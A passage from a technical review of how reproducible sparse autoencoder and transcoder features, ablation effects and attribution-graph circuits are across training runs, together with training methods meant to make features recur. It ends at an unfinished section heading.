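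"The model represents X" is a stronger claim than "the label X is accurate." An accurate label shows that the model's activations contain enough information to detect X, and retraining the SAE doesn't remove that information. But the random-model results show that this information may come straight from the input. To claim that the model learned X, a researcher needs to rule this out, for example by checking that the same method doesn't find X in a copy of the model with random weights. Showing that the model uses X requires interventions that change its output.

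A feature that recurs across seeds is less likely to be an accident of one SAE's training. But Song and colleagues warn that recurrence doesn't prove that the label is right or that the concept is meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of those the model actually uses.

"The model has no feature for X" is the hardest claim to support from one SAE training run. In Paulo and Belrose's main comparison, 58% of the features in each SAE had no counterpart in the other. A researcher with only one SAE could easily conclude that the model lacks a concept that the other SAE has a feature for.

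Training more runs raises the chance of finding a feature at least once, but rare features can take many runs. A feature that appears in 30% of runs has only about a 4% chance of being absent from all of nine runs. For a feature that appears in 5% of runs, that chance is 63%, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

A search through labels can also miss a feature that exists but is poorly labeled. Even if no SAE has a single feature for the concept, the model may still represent it in a way that SAEs split among several features.

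Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could use SAEs to list all of a model's features and so verify claims such as that it "will never lie". This check would require a list with no relevant feature missing, which a single SAE can't provide.

### Why rare concepts are most exposed

Rare concepts contribute little to the average reconstruction error, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by representing them. Song and colleagues found that their SAEs favoured common concepts in synthetic data, and they expect different runs to learn features for the rarest concepts inconsistently or not at all.

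Rare features are also harder to label. If a researcher wants to score a label on 100 activating texts from a sample of 10 million tokens, the feature must activate at least ten times per million tokens. Some features in real SAEs activate less often, so the researcher would need a larger sample or texts chosen to contain the concept. A researcher who labels features from ordinary text may therefore overlook a rare concept even if the SAE has a feature for it.

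Song and colleagues warn that this could affect features for minority groups, languages with little training text and infrequent behaviours. If researchers discard features that don't reappear after retraining, they may remove the ones that matter for an audit of bias or safety. To check for a rare concept, a researcher could instead collect texts with and without it and train a classifier on the model's activations. That test doesn't depend on whether any SAE run learned a feature for the concept.

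## Do ablation effects and circuits carry over to another run?

Suppose ablating one SAE's French feature makes a model stop answering in French. Ablating a feature from a second run may not have the same effect, even if its vector or label matches, so researchers have to test the effect directly.

### Ablating a feature and its match

Li tested single ablations on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired each sampled feature with its one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs.

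For each pair, Li ablated the first feature, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the model's output, $\delta$. Li then restored the first feature and ablated its match, using the second SAE's own activations, to get a second change, $\delta'$. The output error compares the two over 500 images that Li had kept out of SAE training:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}.$$

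A pair passes if the error $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. The error is 0.25 if the second ablation has the same effect at half the strength, and 1 if it has no effect.

| Model and layer | SAE width | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) | 1,301 | 80% |
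| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |

"Both cosines" means the cosine between the two decoder vectors and the one between the two encoder vectors. Pairs with either cosine below 0.7 almost never passed. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so chance cannot explain the passes in the table. Of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7, 11% to 41% still failed.

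At the same SAE width, the share of DINOv2 pairs that passed rose from 12% at layer 6 to 41% at layer 11. (Li used the wider layer 11 setting to develop the test, so its figures are less independent than the others.) Most of the rise comes from layer 11 having more pairs with high cosines. The lower share at layer 6 is probably not mainly due to the ablation passing through six more layers, though these could magnify small differences. The error between the two features' contributions at layer 6, before any later layer ran, correctly predicted all but 34 of the 2,560 outcomes.

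Sparsity may explain part of the difference between layers. Li trained every SAE with the same sparsity penalty, which left 552 features active per token at layer 6 but 76 in the narrower SAEs at layer 11. In language models, runs agreed less when more features were allowed to be active, so the test cannot separate the effects of depth and sparsity.

### Why similar vectors can have different effects

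Two features with identical decoder vectors can still have different ablation effects, because they can activate in different places. Suppose a feature in run A activates equally on ten patches that show a dog. Its match in run B has an identical decoder vector, but run B has a separate feature for dogs' ears, and the dog feature activates on only seven of the ten patches. Ablating run B's dog feature leaves the other three patches unchanged. The error at the edited layer is 3/10, or 0.30, which is already above the limit.

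The error also depends on how strongly the match activates. If it activates on all ten patches but 1.5 times as strongly, the error is $0.5^2=0.25$, and at twice the strength it is 1. The other features in a dictionary can affect where and how strongly a feature activates, because training divides reconstruction among them.

Two ablations that look alike at the edited layer can also affect later layers differently. Li found one pair with an error of 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on three separate sets of images. Such cases were rare, and at layer 6, checking the edited layer took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. A researcher can therefore screen many matches at the edited layer and save the full test for the edits that matter most.

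These results come from SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, trained on images. The reasons for failure also apply to language models, but the percentages may differ.

### What an attribution graph takes from the dictionary

An attribution graph takes both its nodes and its edges from the dictionary. In the simplest case, where each feature writes to a single layer, the weight of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

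$$w_{s\to t}=e_t^{\mathsf T}J\,d_s.$$

Here $d_s$ is the decoder vector of the source, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the target, and the matrix $J$ maps a small change at one layer to the resulting change at the other. Ameisen and colleagues compute $J$ with the model's attention patterns and normalisation held fixed. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose features have a separate decoder vector for each layer they write to. A feature from another run would have to reproduce all of those vectors to match completely.

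A match that passes the usual threshold can leave an edge's weight almost undetermined. Suppose $J$ is the identity, the source's decoder vector is $(1,0)$, and the target's encoder vector is $(0.8,0.6)$, so the weight is 0.8. In a new run, the source's counterpart could have the vector $(0.70,0.71)$ or $(0.70,-0.71)$. Both have a cosine of 0.7 with the original, but the weight is 0.99 with the first vector and 0.13 with the second. A researcher would probably keep the first edge and prune the second.

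Reconstruction error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace what caused the errors. Suppose a target feature receives a total input of 10: 6 from a feature for legal text, 3 from a feature for country names and 1 from an error node. If another run lacks the country feature and nothing replaces it, the error node supplies 4 instead of 1. The total is still 10 because it depends only on the target's encoder vector and the model's own activations. The dictionary determines how the graph divides that total, and therefore how much of it the researcher can explain.

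### The chance that a whole circuit returns

In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the average feature had a counterpart in about 75% of other runs. If a circuit has ten features and each reappears in another run with probability 0.75, independently of the others, all ten reappear with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. At 0.95, the lowest rate for a stable feature, the probability is 60%. Pruned attribution graphs often contain hundreds of nodes, and with 100 features at 0.95, the probability falls to 0.6%.

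Features probably don't return independently, though. One run might represent French with a single feature, while another uses separate features for French verbs, menus and place names. The features in the French part of a circuit could then change together, making them more likely to either all return or all disappear. Competition for space in the dictionary has the opposite effect, because the return of one feature makes another's return less likely. If each of ten features has a 75% chance of returning, the chance that all ten return could be anywhere from 0 to 75%, depending on how the features are related. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten return must be between 50% and 95%.

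Features also differ in their chances of returning. In Li's narrower DINOv2 SAEs, 368 of the 640 sampled features passed the ablation test in all four other runs. If every feature had a 70% chance of passing in each run, only about 153 would have passed all four. These differences would not change the average chance that ten features drawn at random from a dictionary all return. But they could matter for circuits, because pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, and these may be more stable than most.

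Some evidence suggests that stable features have more influence on average. On GPT-2, removing stable features damaged the reconstruction more than removing unstable ones. In Li's image models, the features that passed in all four other runs usually accounted for more of the activations' variance than random sets of the same size. This advantage was clear in nine of the ten SAEs in two settings, but in only one of the five narrower DINOv2 SAEs. A feature with little influence on average can still matter for a particular prompt. For example, a circuit for citing Supreme Court cases might depend on one rare, unstable feature. If that feature returns in 5% of runs, the complete circuit can return in at most 5% of runs.

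### Rewriting one run's graph in another run's features

Requiring every node to reappear may be too strict, since several features in a new run could together replace one old feature. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much of a graph carries over when features can be combined. Li trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, allowing 32 active features per token. Six runs with different seeds gave 30 ordered pairs of a source run, A, and a target run, B.

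Li approximated each decoder vector of run A by a sum of at most 32 decoder vectors of run B, with no negative weights, and did the same for the encoder vectors. These sparse maps replace one-to-one matching. Let the columns of $D_A$ be run A's decoder vectors at layer 3, and the rows of $E_A$ its encoder vectors at layer 4. The matrix of all connection weights between the two layers is then $W_A=E_AJD_A$. Li's transfer theorem states that if the sums are exact, so that $D_A=D_BM$ and $E_A=NE_B$, then

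$$W_A=E_AJD_A=N(E_BJD_B)M=NW_BM.$$

The matrices $M$ and $N$ contain the weights of the sums. Because $J$ belongs to the language model, it is the same for both runs. The theorem holds even if no feature of one run has a counterpart in the other, and the two dictionaries can have different widths.

For example, suppose run A has a French feature with decoder vector $0.6\,b_1+0.8\,b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are decoder vectors of run B. If the connections from $b_1$ and $b_2$ to some target have weights of 2 and 1, the connection from the French feature to that target has a weight of $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$. A researcher with only run B can therefore calculate this connection in run A's graph if they know the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8.

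In practice the sums are only approximate, so Li scored each transfer by the share of the original graph's squared norm (the sum of its squared weights) that it reproduced. A perfect transfer scores 1. On the whole graph, one-to-one matching scored 0.22 and sparse maps scored 0.57. Some of the 0.57 comes from being free to choose 32 vectors out of thousands, but when Li rotated run B's vectors at random, the score was only 0.13.

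When Li scored only the connections between features active in run A at each position, sparse maps reached 0.85. The connections that matter for a particular text therefore transferred much better than connections across the whole dictionary.

Individual features were much less reproducible than this suggests. A single vector from the other run closely matched (cosine of at least 0.9) only 20% of the decoder vectors and 12% of the encoder vectors. Even a sum of 32 vectors fell below that threshold for 29% of decoder vectors and 76% of encoder vectors.

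Longer training might improve these results. Li trained each SAE on about 200 million activations, compared with 8.2 billion tokens for public SAEs on the same model. The share of closely matching features was still rising with the length of training.

### What happens near the selection cutoff

The score of 0.85 uses every feature of run B, including those with zero activation at that position. An ordinary attribution graph contains only active features. When Li restricted run B's graph to active features, the score fell to 0.47. One-to-one matching scored 0.36 under the same restriction, so combining features lost most of its advantage.

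A small example shows why. Suppose that a TopK SAE allows two active features and the encoder gives four features these scores:

| Feature | Score | Activation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | −4.0 |

A feature's margin is how far its score must move, with the other scores held fixed, before the feature becomes active or inactive. If feature 3's score rises by 0.2, its activation jumps from 0 to 5.1 and feature 2's drops from 5.0 to 0. This small difference in scores replaces feature 2 with feature 3 as a node in the graph.

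Retraining can change the graph in the same way. Suppose $b_2$ in the French example falls just below the cutoff in run B. The full set of weights still contains its connection to the target, but the graph of active features leaves it out, so the weight reconstructed for the French feature drops from 2 to 1.2. Even when a feature had a near-identical partner, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.9, that partner was active at the same position in only 84% of cases.

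To check that features near the cutoff explained the loss, Li put inactive features back into run B's graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73% of the drop, while a random tenth recovered 11%. But a tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600 features per position, fifty times the number of active ones. Adding that many recovers most of the lost connections but makes the graph too large for a researcher to read.

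The drop was almost the same, from 0.85 to 0.51, for two runs that shared their initial weights but received the training data in a different order.

The set of active features can differ even when the model is doing the same thing. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's version of the graph predicts these changes by estimating the new scores and then applying the TopK rule again. In one pair on Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.74 to 0.12.

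Li then used the predictions to estimate how zeroing a feature changes the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The more accurate activations gave worse estimates, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the model, changes in the SAE's reconstruction error largely cancelled the effect of features crossing the cutoff, and the estimates left those changes out.

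This suggests that some of the disagreement between two runs' graphs comes from how the SAEs describe the activations and has little effect on the output. The evidence covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, and Li did not run this output test across seeds. ReLU SAEs may also lose less than TopK SAEs when researchers keep only active features. In a ReLU SAE, a feature's activation changes gradually as it crosses zero. Features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change in activations, compared with 73% to 84% for features that crossed the cutoff in the TopK SAEs.

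### Transcoder features that match neurons

Many published circuits are built from transcoder features, so the stability of those features matters more for these circuits than the stability of SAE features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of the language model Gemma 3 4B, changing only the initialisation seed within each pair. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

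They also looked for neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron in the model's MLP. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

| Transcoder width | Shared features | Neuron features | Both | Activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
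| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about thirty times wider only roughly doubled the number of shared features. At the largest width, about 22,000 of a million features (2.2%) were shared, which is close to the number of neurons the model has at this layer (20,480). Shabalin and Piotrowski call these features stable, but they compared each transcoder with only one other run, so their results don't show that the features would return in 95% of runs.

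Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most shared features are neuron features, which is true up to a width of 256,000, where the proportion is 62%, but not at one million, where it is slightly under half. The table more strongly supports the converse, that most neuron features are shared, since about nine in ten had a counterpart in the other run at every width. Among the remaining features, the share with a counterpart fell from about 9% in the narrowest transcoder to about 1% in the widest.

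This difference may arise because neurons are part of the language model and do not change when researchers retrain the transcoder, so every run has the same targets. Other features have no fixed target, and in a TopK transcoder of intermediate width, many of their encoder vectors stayed close to their random starting directions. Insufficient training, or a training method that leaves these features almost unchanged, could therefore explain part of their low reproducibility.

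The result may also depend on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that ever activated had moved well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that JumpReLU transcoders have many recurring features that don't match neurons. The 2.2% figure comes from one very wide TopK transcoder at one layer, so it can't be used as a general estimate for published circuits.

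For circuits, a feature's position in the model may matter as much as the average rate at which features return. In all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, neuron features made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of layers. In early layers, they made up at most a third. If neuron features return as reliably elsewhere as they did at layer 22, the later parts of a circuit should be easier to reproduce than the earlier parts.

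Some important features do correspond to neurons. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In transcoders for that model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that matched these neurons. Ablating the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Researchers could probably describe this circuit again using a transcoder from another run, or without a transcoder.

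Building every circuit directly from neurons would remove the dependence on a transcoder's seed but lose some specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, they found a transcoder feature that activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while almost no neurons did. Neurons can also be polysemantic when their activations are weak. A researcher interested in such phrases may have to accept less reproducible features or check each feature in several runs.

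### Circuits can vary even when the dictionary doesn't

Two researchers can get different circuits from the same transcoder if they prune the attribution graph differently. Parekh (2026) measured this in *CIRCUS* by pruning each graph under several settings and recording how often each edge survived. An edge is core if it survives every setting, contingent if it survives at least half but not all, and noise if it survives fewer than half.

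The settings have to differ in more than strictness, because if every stricter setting keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep, the core is just what the strictest setting keeps. Parekh therefore combined strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges, and vice versa.

Across nine such settings on Gemma-2-2B, two pruned versions of the same graph had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 (the number of edges found in both versions divided by the number found in at least one). The core still kept about 81% of the full graph's total edge weight, averaged over 50 prompts. In a smaller analysis with three settings, only 2.5% of edges were core and 73% were noise.

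Parekh also replaced the activations of core nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer 57% as much as replacing all the nodes found under at least one setting. Replacing an equal number of random nodes moved it 20% as much. The core nodes therefore had a real effect on the output, but the other nodes also contributed a good deal.

CIRCUS uses one transcoder and one graph per prompt, so a core edge is robust only to the choice of pruning settings. If a transcoder retrained with a new seed has no counterpart for the feature at one end of the edge, the new graph won't contain that edge, no matter how many pruning settings it survived in the old one.

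Circuits can also vary when no dictionary is involved. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits made of connections between a language model's own components, such as attention heads and MLPs. These components have fixed identities, so researchers do not need to match them between analyses. Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on resampled sets of prompts for GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three simple tasks, including subject-verb agreement.

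The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Two circuits with 20 edges each would share about 14 edges at that level. Rewording the prompts had a smaller effect, with an average index of 0.80. Changing the method could have a much larger effect, and some settings gave circuits whose index with a typical circuit for the same model and task was below 0.1. Several of these circuits were very small, with as few as three edges, so changing one or two edges could lower the index considerably.

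Part of the variation comes from the model's behaviour on different prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection on one task in GPT-2, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They recommend that researchers who publish a circuit also resample the prompts and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits.

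Circuits from two SAE runs can have low overlap because of differences in the prompts, pruning settings or estimation method, as well as the seed. To isolate the seed's effect, a researcher should keep these fixed and change only the dictionary. Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts with a single dictionary would then give a baseline. If circuits overlap by 0.55 in the baseline and 0.50 across seeds on the same prompts, the choice of prompts has about as much influence as the seed. If the baseline overlap is 0.90 instead, most of the variation comes from the dictionary or from the way the researcher matched its features.

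### What can transfer when the features don't

A circuit's overall explanation may survive even if its individual nodes do not. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, each box in the simplified diagram represents a group of similar features, such as those for the word "Digital" or those that promote "DAG". A new run might divide these groups into different features but still show a path from the words through their first letters to "DAG". A researcher could compare the runs by matching whole groups and adding up the edges between them, which would measure one group's total influence on another even if the number of features in each group had changed.

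Li's sparse maps give some reason to expect that ablating a combination of features from another run can reproduce the effect of ablating a single feature, since such combinations preserved most of the connection weights when inactive features were included. But in the image experiments, when a feature had no close match in the other run, ablating a weighted combination of that run's features almost never reproduced its effect. Both results can hold because inactive features can help reconstruct connection weights but contribute nothing to an ablation.

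Matching diagrams are therefore not enough to show that a circuit has transferred. A researcher could ablate the "Digital" group in each run and compare the two changes in the model's output, using the error measure Li used for single features. If both ablations make the model less likely to answer "DAG" by the same amount, and have similar effects on its other candidate outputs, then both runs support the claim that the model relies on that group's information. The claim about which individual features carry the information would still apply only to the run where the researcher found them.

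## Can training make the same features recur?

Labels, ablations and circuits from one run would be easier to reuse in another if SAE features nearly always recurred. The simplest way to make more features recur is to change the settings of an ordinary SAE. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, allowing fewer active features or using ReLU instead of TopK made more features stable but worsened reconstruction. Longer training avoided this trade-off but still left about 8% of features unstable.

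A narrower dictionary often has a larger percentage of stable features but fewer of them in total. At layer 7 of GPT-2, 44.7% of the features were stable in SAEs with 16,384 features and 43.2% in SAEs with 65,536. That is about 7,300 stable features in the narrow dictionary and 28,300 in the wide one, though some of those in the wide one could be near-copies. A researcher who chooses the narrow SAE for its higher percentage may miss most of the features that recur.

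Gerasimov and colleagues also tried changing how the loss measures reconstruction error. Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie in directions along which the activations hardly vary. The usual squared error gives training little reason to represent those directions accurately. For an error vector $r$, they used the loss

$$r^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}r,$$

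where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which gives the usual loss, to 1. If the activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, then at $\alpha=1$ the same squared error counts about a hundred times as much in the second direction. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce instability, but it substantially lowered the explained variance.

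### Tying decoder vectors to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its decoder vectors anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict them to the region that the data occupy. They first run k-means, an algorithm that sorts activation vectors into clusters, and keep the average of each cluster, called its centroid. Each decoder vector is then a weighted average of the centroids $c_j$ plus a small offset:

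$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}c_j+\lambda_i,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,\quad \|\lambda_i\|\le\delta.$$

Training adjusts the weights and offsets but leaves the centroids fixed. Without its offset, each decoder vector would lie in the convex hull of the centroids, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The offsets are there because 32,000 centroids cannot capture all the extreme points of the data.

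Fel and colleagues compared four runs of each method with 2,000 features on the image model DINOv2. Archetypal SAEs with the offset had an average matched cosine of 0.93, while TopK SAEs had 0.54. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this agreement came from initialization. In the published implementation, feature $i$ starts with all its weight on centroid $i$ and no offset. Every run uses the same centroids, so all the archetypal dictionaries are identical before training. The encoders and the order of the data can differ, but the stability score compares only decoders. The TopK SAEs started from different random decoders.

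Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is convergence from different starting points. Two runs can agree at the end because they began with the same dictionary and changed little. If they began far apart and became more similar, the data or the training method must have caused them to converge.

Brzozowski and Chung tested for convergence by tracking pairs of SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M over 50 million tokens. Archetypal SAEs with the shared start had a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 1 throughout. With random starting weights and offsets, their average cosine rose from 0.12 to about 0.65, while ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached about 0.83. The archetypal constraint thus allowed some convergence but slowed it.

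They also trained ordinary TopK SAEs with the k-means initialization but without the constraint. The table shows average matched cosines (converted from the distances they report) and explained variance.

| Training method | DINOv2 cosine | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia cosine | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.80 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
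| TopK, shared k-means start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced more agreement than the shared start combined with the constraint. The archetypal runs began with a cosine of 1 and ended at 0.76, so training made them less similar.

These experiments are small. The image data came from a single class, rabbits, and explained variance was far below the 89% that Fel and colleagues reached on the full image collection. Brzozowski and Chung did not search for better settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere. But runs that start from identical dictionaries can't show convergence in any setting. A fairer comparison would repeat k-means for every run, with a new seed or a different sample of activations.

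Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate problem with the cosine. If activations lie far from zero, their centroids all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the centroids $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, $(10,0)$, they point in opposite directions. The average cosine between different centroids was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2 before this correction, and about zero on both after it. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The results in the table above include the correction, so the case against the shared start doesn't depend on this point.

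Archetypal SAEs may still have advantages that the re-examination did not test. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether single features indicated which objects were present. Archetypal SAEs with the offset scored 94% to 96%, and TopK SAEs scored 81% to 83%. The collages drew on 9 to 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would score roughly 56% to 80%. K-means alone scored about 77%, so the centroids don't fully explain the result. Training a TopK SAE from the same centroids would show how much the constraint adds.

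The constraint also seems to transfer poorly to text. It reduced explained variance by 18 percentage points in the Pythia experiment above, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on language-model activations.

### Aligning each feature's encoder and decoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a different constraint, which links each feature's two vectors. Suppose that an activation vector is exactly $a\,d_i$, so feature $i$ alone should reconstruct it with activation $a$. With no biases, the encoder computes $a\,(e_i\cdot d_i)$, which equals $a$ only if

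$$e_i\cdot d_i=1.$$

In ordinary SAEs, this product is near 1 for many features and near 0 for many others. In one SAE, features with a higher product were more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65). They also tended to have better labels, but that correlation was only 0.32.

Aligned training fixes the product at 1 for every feature. The training program learns a free vector $v_i$ and computes the encoder vector from it:

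$$e_i=v_i+\frac{1-v_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i.$$

With $d_i=(0.6,0.8)$ and $v_i=(1,0)$, the product $v_i\cdot d_i$ is 0.6, so the formula adds $0.4\,d_i$ to $v_i$ and gives $e_i=(1.24,0.32)$. Then $e_i\cdot d_i=0.744+0.256=1$. The formula fixes only the part of the encoder vector that lies along the decoder vector, so in a 768-dimensional space the encoder vector can still vary in the other 767 dimensions. A stricter method, weight tying, makes the two vectors equal, but in Brzozowski and Chung's comparison it worsened reconstruction.

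Aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, at three widths and four sparsity settings. The method adds no settings to tune and almost no compute. It also nearly eliminated dead features, which made up about 20% of ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. However, in a test of removing an unwanted concept from a classifier, ordinary SAEs did slightly better on Gemma when few features were active.

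The evidence on recurrence is more limited. Brzozowski and Chung tracked nearest-neighbour cosines between SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. They report that aligned SAEs agreed more throughout training, but don't say by how much.

Part of the improvement could come from having fewer dead features. Dead features lower the average cosine similarity between runs, so eliminating them could raise the average even if no feature that was already active became more reproducible. Researchers would have to compare active features separately to rule this out. They would also have to train for longer, because the main experiments used only 50 million tokens and a method that converges faster can look more reproducible early in training.

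### Giving features a fixed order

Ordered SAEs, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, introduced, make the position of a feature matter. Their loss averages the reconstruction error over every initial portion of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\,\Bigl\|h-\sum_{i\le \ell}z_i d_i\Bigr\|^2,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ features. In the toy SAE, "fromage" has the code $(0,0,6,5)$, with the French feature third and the food feature fourth. The first three features reconstruct only the French part, which leaves a squared error of 25. If the two features swap places, the first three reconstruct only the food part, and the error is 36. Training therefore favours putting the French feature first, whereas an ordinary SAE has the same loss either way.

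Giving features a fixed order during training could help them recur, because the early features have to reconstruct activations without the later ones. This may rule out some of the alternative dictionaries that an ordinary loss allows. The order itself doesn't make features recur, since matching features across runs already ignores their order. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique if the spark condition holds, reconstruction is perfect and the true features have a frequency order. The proof assumes that the loss ranks features by frequency, but a rare feature with large activations could reduce the error more than a common one with small activations.

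In a synthetic test with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 between runs and 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.57 and 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In a second synthetic test, based on one by Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs had a clearer order but were about as consistent as the best alternatives.

On real activations, the gain was limited to the beginning of the dictionary. Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which use a similar loss but apply it to only a few initial portions of the dictionary. They trained nine SAEs of each type, with 4,096 features each, on Gemma-2 2B. The ordered SAEs were more consistent on the early features, but their advantage over one Matryoshka type disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features, and they were less consistent over the whole dictionary. On Pythia-70M,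 that advantage ended after about 128 features, and another Matryoshka type was more consistent than ordered SAEs. Ordered SAEs also took more compute and reconstructed activations slightly worse.

Two ordered SAEs that started from the same seed had an average cosine similarity of 0.8, even though they trained on different text collections. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later features had barely moved from their starting vectors. As with the archetypal SAEs, features can therefore match because of a shared starting point rather than because training found the same features twice.

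### Combining several runs

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, an early attempt to increase agreement, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs side by side and add a penalty that pushes them towards similar features. They report up to 21% lower reconstruction loss on GPT-2, but training two SAEs takes twice as much compute as training one. Agreement within such a pair is not evidence that the SAEs found the same features independently, because each influences the other. Comparing SAEs from two separately trained pairs would be a better test.

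*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines SAEs after training. Its simplest method, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of several SAEs trained from different initial weights. Averaging eight SAEs with 16,384 features each is equivalent to using one SAE with 131,072 features and dividing every activation by eight. This can reduce the random error in reconstruction, but it doesn't make any feature recur, because the combined dictionary contains every feature from every run, including those that appeared in only one.

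Gerasimov and colleagues instead use repeated runs to choose which features to keep:

1. They train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. They go through the features one run at a time and add each to a pool, unless its cosine with a feature already there is at least 0.7.
3. They estimate how often each pooled feature reappears among the source runs.
4. They use the 16,384 features with the highest rates as the starting point for a new SAE.
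5. They tune the new SAE on about 2 million tokens.

After tuning, the SAE built from recurrent features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its average label score was also higher (0.85 versus 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly a researcher can remove or change one concept. An SAE built from the features with the lowest rates did worse than a randomly initialised SAE trained for the same 2 million tokens.

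This is the best evidence so far that training can make features recur without worsening reconstruction, at least on GPT-2. Most of the compute goes to the source runs. Ten runs of 1 billion tokens each require as much training data as one run of 10 billion, while the final tuning adds almost nothing. Using only a few source runs takes less compute but makes the estimated rates less precise.

The pool also depends on the order of the runs. Suppose three runs have vectors at 0°, 40° and 80° in a plane. If the procedure starts with the vector at 0°, it drops the one at 40° and keeps the one at 80°. If it starts with the vector at 40°, it drops the other two. Two teams with different source runs could therefore get different dictionaries, even if every feature in each has a high reappearance rate. To test this, the teams could build their SAEs from separate sets of runs and compare the results.

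Tuning also undid some of the selection. In one example, every chosen feature had a rate of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but some had lower rates afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to suggest that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction.

### Shared discovery or shared bias?

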